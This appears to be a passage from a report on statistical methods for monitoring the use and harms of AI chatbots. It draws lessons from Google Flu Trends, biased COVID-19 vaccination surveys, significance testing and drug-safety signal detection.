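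A rise in posts may not mean a rise in use or harm. Software that misses sarcasm would classify "Great, another upgrade that forgets everything" as praise, and people are probably more sarcastic during a backlash. Mixed views are also hard to classify. When GPT-4o came out, many people were excited by the voice features in OpenAI's demonstration and annoyed that they couldn't use them yet, but a post that said both could get only one label. Rahimzadeh and colleagues restricted their comparison to posts that mention a single model, which makes it clearer what the feeling is about but excludes people who were comparing products.

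Changing the labelling method can also create a trend. In the table, switching from the simple prompt to the final one reduces the number of posts labelled positive from 50 to 34, although the posts are the same. The researchers chose the sample so that the simple prompt gave each label to 50 posts, so the effect on a whole forum would be different, but it could still be large. In *What's in a prompt?*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on four labelling tasks, including sentiment, and found that minor changes to the prompt could greatly change the mix of labels.

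A team that changes its monitor's model or prompt should therefore relabel the old posts too, or at least run both versions for a while. Rahimzadeh and colleagues ran an open model on their own computers, so they can keep using the same version. Someone who rents a model from an AI company may have to switch when the company withdraws it.

More specific questions can help. Rowe and colleagues warn that sentiment analysis tends to flatten ambiguity and overlook context, so they had their model answer six questions about each post instead, such as who had suffered the harm and how serious the writer thought it was. For five of the questions, between 80% and 100% of the answers they checked were correct. For the sixth, which asked who had been using the AI tool, 67% were correct. The human checkers also disagreed most on that question, because many posts don't make clear who the user was.

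Even when posts are labelled accurately, the share with a given label can stay steady while their subjects change. On r/ChatGPT, the share of posts with personal stories of benefit shows no significant trend over the three years. Within those posts, however, the share about mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o to 41% afterwards.

### What went wrong with Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is a well-documented failure of a live indicator. Launched in November 2008, it used people's searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published figures based on doctors' reports of patients with flu-like symptoms, but these took one to two weeks to appear. Google could produce an estimate in about a day.

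Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) explained the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that together followed those figures best. Their indicator was the combined share of these 45 among all searches. When they tested it on a later period, its correlation with the CDC's figures averaged 0.97, out of a maximum of 1.

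Google Flu Trends failed within months of its launch, when it underestimated the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, which spread outside the usual season. Google revised the model that September, but it later began to overestimate flu. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At the peak of the 2012–13 winter, its estimate was about twice the CDC's figure.

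The likely causes of the overestimates fit the same breakdown as posts about AI. The number of flu searches depends on how many people are ill, how likely they are to search, and whether they use one of the chosen phrases. Healthy people also search if the news worries them, and Google blamed the heavy press coverage of flu that winter. Lazer and colleagues accepted that this may have contributed, but pointed out that one winter's news could not explain two years of overestimates.

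"The Parable of Google Flu" suggests that changes to Google's search engine may have caused Google Flu Trends to overestimate flu. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have led more people to search for flu. Anyone monitoring AI products faces the same problem, because an update can change what people post about as well as how they use the product.

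Lazer and colleagues also criticised how Google had chosen the searches. Google had compared 50 million candidates with only 1,152 data points, so some were bound to match by chance. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. Outsiders could not check how much each cause contributed, because Google never released the 45 searches it chose.

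The searches still contained useful information. Lazer and colleagues found that a forecast based only on the CDC's older figures had an average error about a third smaller than Flu Trends, and a forecast combining the two had an error about half the size of Flu Trends' error. Google added CDC data to its model in 2014 but stopped publishing estimates the following year.

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) developed the combination further in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. Their model uses the CDC's figures for the past year along with current searches, and recalculates the weight given to each search term every week. If people start searching for flu more often for reasons other than illness, the model adjusts once the next CDC figures come in. It was more accurate than Flu Trends, but it depends on the CDC continuing to count patients.

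Public monitoring of AI products has no equivalent of the CDC's weekly count. OpenAI's Signals could partly serve as one for common uses such as writing, and daily posts could cover the months between its updates. Signals couldn't yet do this for emotional support, because its first release did not report that use separately.

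## Who is missing from online communities, and can surveys fill the gap?

The CDC could check Google's flu estimates against doctors' reports, which include patients whether or not anyone searched for their symptoms. The nearest equivalent for AI products is a survey of people chosen at random, most of whom will never have posted about a chatbot. Such surveys help show who is missing from the forums, although they also have gaps.

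### Who uses Reddit and X

About a quarter of American adults (26%) use Reddit, up from 18% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025). Pew, an American polling organisation, found that men and adults under 30 are more likely than others to use it. About four in ten college graduates use Reddit, compared with only 15% of adults with no education beyond high school. Only 10% of adults visit X daily.

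Far fewer people post on r/ChatGPT than use ChatGPT. Roughly 90,000 people posted there in three years, or about one for every 9,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

ChatGPT's users are also younger than the general public, so a forum with mostly young members represents them better than it represents all adults. But the age gap is narrowing. The table shows the share of American adults who use ChatGPT, from Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026).

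| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2025 | 34% | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

In 2023, adults under 30 were about eight times as likely to use ChatGPT as those aged 65 or over. By 2025 they were six times as likely, and by 2026 three times. The drop between 2025 and 2026 is less certain because Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, but the gap had already begun to close. If Reddit's users stay young while ChatGPT's get older, Reddit will represent ChatGPT's users less well each year.

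Pew Research Center (2026) found that women are slightly more likely than men to use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Women are less likely to use Reddit or X, however, which on its own would make posts on those sites understate how common this use is.

The political make-up of X has changed quickly. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Democrats who used it fell from 26% to 19%, while the share of Republicans rose from 20% to 24%. The two parties' supporters now hold different views on AI, so the average opinion on X could shift without anyone changing their mind.

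### People who leave no posts

Someone who writes only in Hindi will rarely appear on r/ChatGPT, where people post in English, or in the search that Shaffer Shane and colleagues ran on X for words such as "yikes". Online surveys can also underrepresent some groups. In a 2021 health survey that recruited Indians through Facebook, 74% of respondents had at least a college education even after adjustment, compared with 13% of Indian adults (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*).

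Children are missing from most of the evidence. OpenAI excludes users who say they are under 18 from its published usage figures, and the main surveys of AI use cover only adults. Pew surveys teenagers separately and has found that searching for information is one of their top uses of chatbots. However, teenagers who hide a chatbot companion from their parents may also not mention it to a pollster.

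People can also suffer from AI that somebody else uses. For example, an employer's software may reject a job applicant who never learns that software made the decision. The applicant then can't post about it, and the usage records belong to the employer. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) points out that even some workers who use AI don't know it, because it is inside specialised software, so surveys may undercount them.

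Someone who has lost touch with reality may not think anything is wrong. They might post about a great discovery instead of reporting harm, and a person with severe depression might post nothing. Surveys can't easily fill this gap because such cases are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A survey of 5,000 users would include three or four of these people, if they agreed to take part.

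One way round this is to ask people who know them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed Facebook users every day and asked whether they knew anyone in their local community who was ill. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, report that for much of the pandemic the answers correlated strongly with official case counts. The correlation was stronger than for several other indicators, including some based on medical claims from doctors' offices.

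Researchers could also ask survey respondents whether they know someone who has lost touch with reality after long conversations with a chatbot. A sudden rise in the share who say yes would be a reason to investigate. The answers could not be used to count cases, because several respondents may know the same person, and news coverage may affect what they notice.

### Campaigns, automated posts and missing data

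A small group can change a forum's figures considerably. Suppose a forum gets 100 posts a day, three of them about therapy. If ten campaigners each add a post about therapy, the share rises from 3% to about 12%:

(3 + 10) ÷ (100 + 10) ≈ 11.8%

Campaigners may be sincere, as many of those who wanted GPT-4o back surely were. Sincere posts are good evidence of how the campaigners feel, but not of how many others agree. Counting each account once limits the influence of a few frequent posters, though it doesn't help if one person runs many accounts.

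Rowe and colleagues warn that platforms increasingly contain AI-generated text. Analysts would want to exclude automated accounts with no person behind them, but real people may also have a chatbot write their posts, perhaps because their English is poor or because they rely on the chatbot for everything. Filtering out all AI-written text would also exclude these people, including some of the heaviest users.

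Moderators and users also remove posts. Dai and colleagues excluded deleted posts from their r/ChatGPT data, and the collection that Rowe and colleagues used also accounts for deletions. This respects users' wishes, but someone who posted during a crisis may be especially likely to delete the post later. A study of old posts may therefore include fewer serious cases than a live monitor would have captured.

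Getting access to the posts is also difficult. X ended free access to its data feed in 2023, and Reddit began charging heavy users the same year. Rowe and colleagues could use an existing collection of Reddit pages, run by an organisation that some of them belong to. The collection had only some of the comments, so they left out all comments, including replies such as "this happened to me too". They are releasing summaries instead of the original posts, which makes the people who posted harder to find but also the labels harder to check.

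If a platform cuts off all access, a monitor has no new posts to compare with its baseline. Researchers can move a survey more easily by asking the same question of people recruited elsewhere, although changing who responds can change the results.

### Why a large sample can still be wrong

A large sample is not accurate if the people in it differ from everyone else. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error:

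error = correlation × √((N − n) ÷ n) × standard deviation

N is the number of people in the population, and n is the number observed. The correlation is between whether a person is observed and their answer. It is zero if people who post give the same answers, on average, as people who don't. The standard deviation measures how much the answers vary. For a yes-or-no question to which a share p of people would answer yes, it is √(p × (1 − p)).

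Suppose 2% of a chatbot's 800 million users rely on it for therapy, and an analyst works out the share among the 90,000 who post. With a correlation of 0.001, the calculation is:

√((800,000,000 − 90,000) ÷ 90,000) ≈ 94.3

√(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14

error = 0.001 × 94.3 × 0.14 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

The analyst would report 3.3% instead of 2%. In this example, a correlation of only 0.001 means that people who use the chatbot for therapy are about 1.7 times as likely to post as other users, a difference that could easily occur.

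The usual margin of error for 90,000 people chosen at random would be about 0.1 points either way, so an analyst who relied on it would be very confident in the wrong figure. A random sample of about 110 people would typically come as close to the truth. If twice as many people posted, in the same proportions, the analyst would still report 3.3%, with even more confidence. Meng called this the "big data paradox".

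The formula can't correct an estimate by itself, because calculating the correlation requires knowing the true answer.

### The vaccination surveys

For COVID-19 vaccination, researchers did have a good measure of the true answer, because the CDC counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the CDC's figures for American adults with three surveys from early 2021. The Facebook survey had about 250,000 responses a week, and by May it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, was 14 points too high. A survey by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses a week from a carefully recruited panel, stayed close to the official figure.

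Yang and colleagues estimate that the correlation for the Facebook survey was only about 0.008. They also estimate that a random sample of 15 people would have been as accurate as a typical week of the survey.

They found the same pattern in India, where the Facebook survey was typically off by 39 points and a telephone survey about a tenth of its size was off by 16. An error of 16 points is still large, so choosing people carefully does not guarantee a good estimate.

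Reinhart and Tibshirani, who designed the Facebook survey, agree that it overestimated vaccination. But they object that Meng's formula attributes the whole error to who took part, when some people may have answered wrongly. The distinction matters for AI surveys because a better sample won't help if people don't know that the software they use contains AI.

### What surveys have found about AI

Pew surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. One in ten adults, and one in five of those under 30, use them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

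If half of adults use chatbots and a tenth use them for emotional support, then about one in five chatbot users do so. This gives a rough value for the share of emotional users, which OpenAI has not published. If the share is 20% for ChatGPT too, and these users wrote 30.5% of the complaints about GPT-5, they were this many times as likely to complain as other users:

(0.305 ÷ 0.695) ÷ (0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 1.8

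The survey therefore suggests that emotional users were somewhat overrepresented among the complaints. The estimate is rough because Pew asked American adults whether they *ever* use any chatbot in this way, while the complaints came from one forum in a single week.

Surveys also show that people who use AI don't necessarily approve of it. Adults under 30 use chatbots most, but they are more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society and them personally. Usage records alone would suggest that young people are AI's greatest supporters. Among all adults, four in ten expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and about two-thirds think it is advancing too quickly.

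An overall figure can hide larger changes within groups. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026. But it rose 20 points among Democrats, to 74%, and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

Half of adults never use chatbots, so they don't appear in any company's usage records. About seven in ten of them think they are unlikely to start within a year. The major reason they give most often for not using chatbots is lack of interest. Regulators are accountable to these people too, and surveys are one of the few ways to learn their views.

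Pew published these results nearly four months after its interviews. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, aims to be quicker with its Global Pulse, a survey that repeats the same questions every two months in a wide range of countries. *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, by Jackson, reports that people trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interest more than their elected representatives or faith leaders. Only family doctors ranked higher. People also trusted chatbots more than the companies that build them. Jackson considers this a risk, because a chatbot can seem caring but, unlike a doctor, has no duty to the user.

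The Global Pulse also asks whether people know anyone who has lost a job to automation, which can capture effects on people who would not appear in usage records. Its early results are a baseline, and identifying a trend will require asking similar groups of people the same questions in later rounds.

A few survey questions have been repeated over longer periods. Dreksler and colleagues cite one survey in which 28% of British adults in early 2025 were fairly or very worried that their own type of work would be automated in their lifetime, up from 18% in 2019. People may answer differently when asked about the next five years instead of their lifetime.

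### How definitions change the answer

Current measures of AI use at work in the United States range from 16% to 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds more recent figures from employees on a randomly recruited panel.

| What it measures | Date | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | December 2025 | 18% | Allen |
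| Workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Workers whose firm uses language models | November 2025 | 54% | Allen |
| Workers whose firm uses any AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Employed adults who use chatbots for work tasks | February 2026 | 38% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Employees who use AI at work daily | August 2026 | 16% | Gallup |
| Employees who use it at least a few times a week | August 2026 | 32% | Gallup |
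| Employees who use it at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% | Gallup |

Most of these figures can be right at the same time. Suppose an economy has 99 firms of five people and one firm of 505, and only the large firm uses AI, with a fifth of its staff using it. Then 1% of firms use AI, about 50% of workers are at a firm that uses it, and 10% of workers use it. The real economy is similarly uneven. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI.

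Gallup's survey found that 49% of employees say their organisation has integrated AI, but its web page at one point wrongly describes this as 49% of organisations. The share of organisations is probably much lower, because most are small. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use among businesses at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026.

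The wording of a question matters as much as the unit. In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its survey question from whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions", which also covers marketing and administration. The measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). A monitoring system that did not adjust for the new wording would have sent an alert about a surge in AI use.

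Several earlier papers took the low figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms. Economists at the St. Louis Fed attribute the figures to the narrow question, because in Europe five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. But the same ratio would imply a rate of at least 34% for the United States, twice the rate measured with the new question. The economists suggest that listing specific AI technologies, as the European survey does, would prompt more firms to answer yes.

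A regulator who wants to know how many people a faulty work tool could affect would learn more from the figures on workers than from the share of firms. Someone worried about dependence on AI would look at daily use.

### The cost of speed

A survey can also run every day. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes an automated system that has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. It pays each person $0.30 for about two minutes and publishes the answers. The total cost is roughly $4.40 a day, including fees. By the end of May 2026, it had 8,551 respondents.

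On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. Jones gives a margin of about 0.05 either way for each figure, but that looks too narrow. The spread of answers implied by the survey's other results suggests a margin of about 0.18 for 330 people. Even with the wider margin, the fall is too large to be due to chance.

Eleven people are too few to say much about a single day. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the 95% margin of error is:

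1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ number of people)

| Period | People | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11 | ±30 points |
| 1 week | 77 | ±11 points |
| 1 month | 330 | ±5.4 points |
| 1 year | 4,015 | ±1.5 points |

Detecting a change is harder than measuring a level, because both periods have a margin of error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 points, a survey needs this many people in each period:

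2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. At 11 people a day, collecting 1,570 answers takes 143 days, and comparing two such periods takes more than nine months. A survey could collect that many answers every month by asking 52 people a day. At Jones's rates this would cost about $630 a month, which is very little for a government or an AI company.

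Tracking rare harms requires much larger surveys. Detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.14% of people would take more than 33,000 answers in each period, and even then a few careless answers could hide the change or create a false one.

Daily answers help to date a change because the analyst can fit a line through all of them. Jones estimates that support for AI was rising until 18 April 2025 and then began to fall. The standard error is 19 days, so the turning point could lie anywhere from mid-March to late May, even assuming that opinion followed two straight lines. That is precise enough to say that opinion turned in the spring, but not to attribute the change to a particular event.

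### What weighting can repair

Pollsters use *weighting* to correct a sample that contains too many people of one kind. Answers from overrepresented groups count for less, and answers from underrepresented groups count for more.

Suppose 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support, as Pew found, and 7.5% of older adults do. If under-30s are a fifth of all adults, the true overall share is 10%. A sample in which half the people are under 30 would give about 14%:

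0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 7.5% = 13.75%

Weighting the two groups by their real size gives the right answer:

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 10%

Weighting by age works only if the young people in the sample resemble other young people. If people who feel attached to a chatbot are more likely to answer a survey about AI, the survey will overestimate attachment in every age group, and weighting by age won't correct that. The Census Bureau weighted its vaccination survey by education and race as well as age and sex, and still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points.

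Weighting also can't make up for groups that are barely in the sample. Jones recruits through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. Fewer than 5% of the respondents are 65 or over, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. Counting each of them several times would correct the age balance, but they would still all be people who do paid tasks online, whereas three-quarters of Americans that age never use a chatbot.

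Forum posts are harder still to weight, because analysts rarely know an author's age, sex or education.

Researchers can correct a survey better when they know the true total for something closely related to the answer they want. Yang and colleagues used official vaccination figures to adjust the Facebook survey's estimate of how many people were unwilling to get vaccinated. Before the adjustment, the estimate was typically as accurate as one from a random sample of 13 people. Afterwards, it was as accurate as one from a sample of nearly 7,900, though the benchmark for unwillingness was an estimate from another survey. If OpenAI published how many people use ChatGPT daily, weekly or less often, pollsters could adjust their surveys of its users in the same way.

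### When a biased sample is still useful

A biased sample can still reveal that a harm exists, since one well-documented case is enough to justify a test. It can also track change if the bias stays constant. If a forum always overstates a share by 1.3 points, a rise from 3.3% to 4.3% still reflects a true rise of one point. Reinhart and Tibshirani defend the Facebook survey on these grounds, since they designed it to detect sudden increases in illness, not to measure levels. In most states, its vaccination estimates over time had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the CDC's figures. But this is weak evidence, because the share of people who have had a first dose can only go up. Any two series that keep rising will have a high rank correlation, even if one rises much faster.

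Bradley and colleagues found that the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Using the same data, Yang and colleagues later found that the American survey estimated the level of vaccination as accurately as a random sample of 15 people would, but estimated the weekly change as accurately as a random sample of about 10,000. The typical error in the weekly change was only 0.7 percentage points.

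These results are compatible because small errors in the same direction add up. An excess of 0.7 points a week would come to nearly 10 points over the study's 14 weeks. A biased sample can therefore be a good guide to changes over the last few weeks but not over the last few years.

The bias in AI forums is most likely to change when a company changes its product. After the release of GPT-5, even comparing one week with the next was misleading. Over longer periods, the gap between Reddit's users and ChatGPT's may widen as more older people start using ChatGPT.

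Surveys could show whether the bias is changing. A random sample of 5,000 American adults would probably include nobody who had posted on r/ChatGPT, but about 1,300 would use Reddit. Every year, a pollster could ask chatbot users whether they rely on a chatbot for emotional support, and compare the share who do among those who use Reddit and those who don't. If the gap stayed the same, analysts could put more trust in a rise on the forum.

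## How can a real change be told from noise?

A forum's figures rise and fall from day to day even when its bias stays the same. Most of this movement is noise, meaning a change in an indicator without any change in how people use or experience the product. An analyst who treats every rise as a real change will soon have more alerts than anyone can investigate.

### Why indicators move when nothing has changed

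Small daily counts are the most common cause of noise. On r/ChatGPT, the daily share of a subject that averages 2% can range from 0% to nearly 5% by chance alone.

Regular cycles are easier to deal with. Personal use of Claude rises every weekend, so an analyst should compare a Saturday with earlier Saturdays, and December with the previous December. The year-on-year comparison doesn't work for a product less than a year old, and it works badly for one whose audience has doubled since last year.

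News coverage can make people post about a problem they have had for months, much as it made healthy people search for flu. A product release can have an even larger effect. When posts surged on r/ChatGPT after GPT-5's release, a subject that kept its usual number of posts would have fallen from 2% of the forum's posts to less than 0.4%.

Copies of a post are another source of noise, because counting each copy makes one person's experience look like several people's. Xue, Somani and colleagues (2026) built *AskGLP1*, a system that collects online accounts of drugs such as Ozempic, which people take for diabetes or to lose weight. They began with 8.5 million Reddit posts and comments, and 4.7 million remained after they removed any that were short, duplicate, templated or not in English. But they had no account names, so someone who described the same nausea in ten differently worded posts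 would still be counted ten times.

Extreme values also tend to be followed by ordinary ones, an effect known as *regression to the mean*. If a monitor follows 100 subjects that each average 15 posts a week, chance alone will give the busiest one about 25 posts in any given week. The following week it will probably be back to around 15, a fall of 40%. A company that changed its product in response to the 25 posts would probably think the change had worked.

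### Why a run of high days is weaker evidence than it looks

An ordinary significance test treats each day as a separate piece of evidence. On a forum, however, an argument that starts on Monday often continues on Tuesday, so a high day tends to follow another high day. If this dependence fades steadily over time, a series of days contains only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

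effective days = days × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between one day's value and the next. If r is 0.5, then 60 days are worth only 20:

60 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 20

An analyst who counts all 60 will calculate a margin of error that is too small by a factor of about 1.7. A test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time will then raise one about 26% of the time.

Smoothing a chart makes the dependence between nearby days much stronger. Dai and colleagues used 30-day averages in their look back at r/ChatGPT, so each average shares 29 of its 30 days with the next. Their 1,034 daily values therefore contain only about 35 averages with no days in common. They allowed for this with the Newey–West method, which widens the margin of error according to how closely nearby days move together. The method can still correct too little when the dependence is strong and the series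 is short. A simple check is to run the alert rule on old data from a period when nothing important happened and count the alerts.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a well-calibrated test can produce mostly false alarms if real changes are rare. Suppose a company follows 200 indicators, of which five have truly changed. Its test detects 80% of true changes and sends an alert for 5% of the unchanged indicators:

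true alerts = 5 × 0.80 = 4

false alerts = 195 × 0.05 ≈ 10

share of alerts that are right = 4 ÷ (4 + 9.75) ≈ 29%

Here, a 5% false alarm rate means that only 29% of alerts are right, because unchanged indicators outnumber changed ones by 39 to one. People often assume the figure would be 95%.

The company could improve this figure with a stricter threshold, more data or a second data stream. The table shows the effect of each change if the original test used 30 days of data. It assumes the days are independent, errors follow a normal distribution, and the test checks only for increases.

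| Rule | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarm rate | 4 | 9.8 | 29% | 30 days |
| 1% rate, same data | 2.8 | 2.0 | 59% | 30 days |
| 1% rate, longer window | 4 | 2.0 | 67% | 49 days |
| 0.1% rate, longer window | 4 | 0.2 | 95% | 75 days |
| Two independent streams, each at 5% | 3.2 | 0.5 | 87% | 30 days of each |

A stricter threshold on its own makes the company miss more real changes. A longer window avoids this but delays the warning. With a 0.1% false alarm rate, nearly every alert reflects a real change, but the company waits two and a half months instead of one.

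Requiring two data streams to agree looks like the best trade-off, as long as the second is available quickly. If the second stream is a quarterly release of usage figures, the company may have to wait three months for it.

The streams must also be independent. If half of the false alerts in one stream also appeared in the other, perhaps because the same news story affected both, there would be about five false alerts and only 40% of alerts would be right. Xue and colleagues' results show that independent streams are hard to find. They ranked 55 side effects by how often people mentioned them on Reddit, in drug reviews on the health website WebMD, and in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Reddit ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the WebMD ranking but only 0.21 with the FDA ranking. Reddit and WebMD may agree because both reflect what patients feel, or because similar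 people write on both. The analyst can't tell which, so WebMD is a weak check on Reddit.

Researchers have run into the base-rate problem. *Validation of new signal detection methods for web query log data* describes methods for detecting drug side effects from search engine queries. The methods found 80% of the signals that standard methods had found in FDA reports, but also produced many false positives.

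The share of correct alerts depends heavily on how many indicators have truly changed. If 50 of the 200 had changed instead of five, the original rule would produce 40 true alerts and about eight false ones, so 84% would be correct. This may be closer to r/ChatGPT, where many subjects did change over the three years.

### What a limit on false alarms covers

Dai and colleagues' monitor, PuLSE, limits the chance of any false alert to 10%, no matter how often it checks or how many features it tracks. With 200 features, the limit for each would be 0.05%, far stricter than the 5% in the example above. This partly explains why PuLSE's alerts take months.

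Because the limit starts afresh whenever the list of features changes, an analyst who changed it ten times could face a 65% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests were independent:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

"False" also has a narrow meaning here. An alert is false only if the feature's expected share never rose more than 5% above its past average. If a news story or a copied post lifts the share for a few weeks and triggers an alert, that alert counts as correct. The limit also doesn't cover changes the monitor misses. PuLSE's original therapy feature never caused an alert, which was consistent with the guarantee.

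### A real change, an important change and a cause

Before concluding from an alert that a product has caused a problem, people have to judge whether the monitored number really changed, whether the change is large enough to matter, and whether the product caused it. A significance test helps only with the first judgment.

With enough data, almost any change will pass a test of statistical significance. If a company classifies a million messages a month and the share about cooking rises from 2.0% to 2.1%, the increase is about five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the increase is only one cooking message per thousand, which is too small to require action.

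An important change can also be hard to distinguish from noise. On a forum with 3,000 posts a month, posts from people considering suicide might double from three to six. That increase is only about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. A safety team should read all six posts anyway. For more common subjects, it can decide how large a change would justify a response before it knows which indicators have changed.

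A large and statistically certain difference can still mislead about causes, as Xue and colleagues' study shows. On Reddit, 38.3% of posts about side effects of semaglutide, the ingredient in Ozempic, mentioned nausea, compared with 29.1% of such posts about tirzepatide, a newer drug. Each figure comes from more than 65,000 posts. The gap is about 36 times its standard error and appears in every year from 2022 to 2026, and also on WebMD. Yet trials that compared the two drugs directly found similar rates of nausea.

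The posts may differ because different people take the two drugs, or because they write at different stages of treatment. Even two brands with the same ingredient can appear to have different effects. Zepbound and Mounjaro are both tirzepatide, but Zepbound is sold for weight loss and Mounjaro for diabetes. People mentioned fatigue in 14.1% of posts about Zepbound's side effects and 11.3% of posts about Mounjaro's.

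An AI company can test whether an update caused a change by first giving the update to a random half of its users. Outsiders can compare the product's forum with one about a product that did not change, but the two forums may have different kinds of members.

### How drug regulators find unusual reports

Drug regulators have the longest experience with this problem. They rely on *spontaneous reports*, which patients, health workers and manufacturers submit when they suspect a medicine has caused harm. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection, held more than 21 million reports from over 130 countries by the end of 2019.

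These reports don't show how many people took a drug without any trouble, so regulators can't use them to calculate a risk. They ask instead whether an event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Reports of dizziness | Reports of other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

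Dizziness makes up 4% of the reports about drug A and 1% of those about other drugs. Dividing one share by the other gives the *proportional reporting ratio*:

(20 ÷ 500) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 4

The European Medicines Agency uses a close relative, the *reporting odds ratio*, which compares dizziness with other events instead of with the total:

(20 ÷ 480) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 99,000) ≈ 4.1

Its 95% margin of error runs from about 2.6 to 6.5. According to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, a common rule flags a drug and an event when the lower end of this range is at least 1 and there are at least three reports. Drug A and dizziness meet both conditions.

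Rare events need more caution. If analysts expect 0.01 reports and receive one, the simple ratio is 100, although a single report proves little. The WHO's monitoring centre in Uppsala uses a measure called the *information component*, which adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number before dividing. The ratio then falls from 100 to about 2.9:

(1 + 0.5) ÷ (0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 2.9

The information component is the logarithm of this ratio. The centre flags a pair when the lower end of the component's margin of error is above zero. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) covers many refinements, including models for data in which most drugs have no reports of most events.

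A flag of this kind only starts an investigation. Specialists then read the individual reports and look for other explanations, such as the patient's illness or another medicine. Publicity can also produce a flag, because doctors are more likely to report a side effect after reading about it.

### What happened when researchers added social media

A European project called WEB-RADR tested whether these methods would also work on social media posts. Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) reported the main results in *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*. They compared Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs from March 2012 to March 2015 with VigiBase reports from the same period. The methods had to detect harms from two lists, one of 200 safety signals that experts had already validated and one of 62 changes to FDA drug labels. The researchers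 collected 4.3 million posts about the drugs on the first list and 2 million about those on the second.

Each method's score measures how well it ranked true signals above drug-event pairs with no known link. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Measure | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 200 validated signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Score on the 62 label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
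| Validated signals found early, at best | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Label changes found early, at best | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

Social media did no better than chance. Caster and colleagues concluded that this kind of broad search "cannot be recommended" at the expense of other safety work. VigiBase gave early warning of only a third of the validated signals. Both lists consisted of harms that established safety work had confirmed, so the test couldn't measure whether social media can reveal milder effects that nobody had investigated.

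Later reviews were more favourable. In *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, Golder, O'Connor and colleagues (2024) argued that studies on both sides of the debate, including WEB-RADR, often draw conclusions from case studies. The choice of cases and the methods of comparison may have affected the results. Most of the 60 studies they reviewed supported using social media in addition to established sources, but the review did not assess the quality of those studies.

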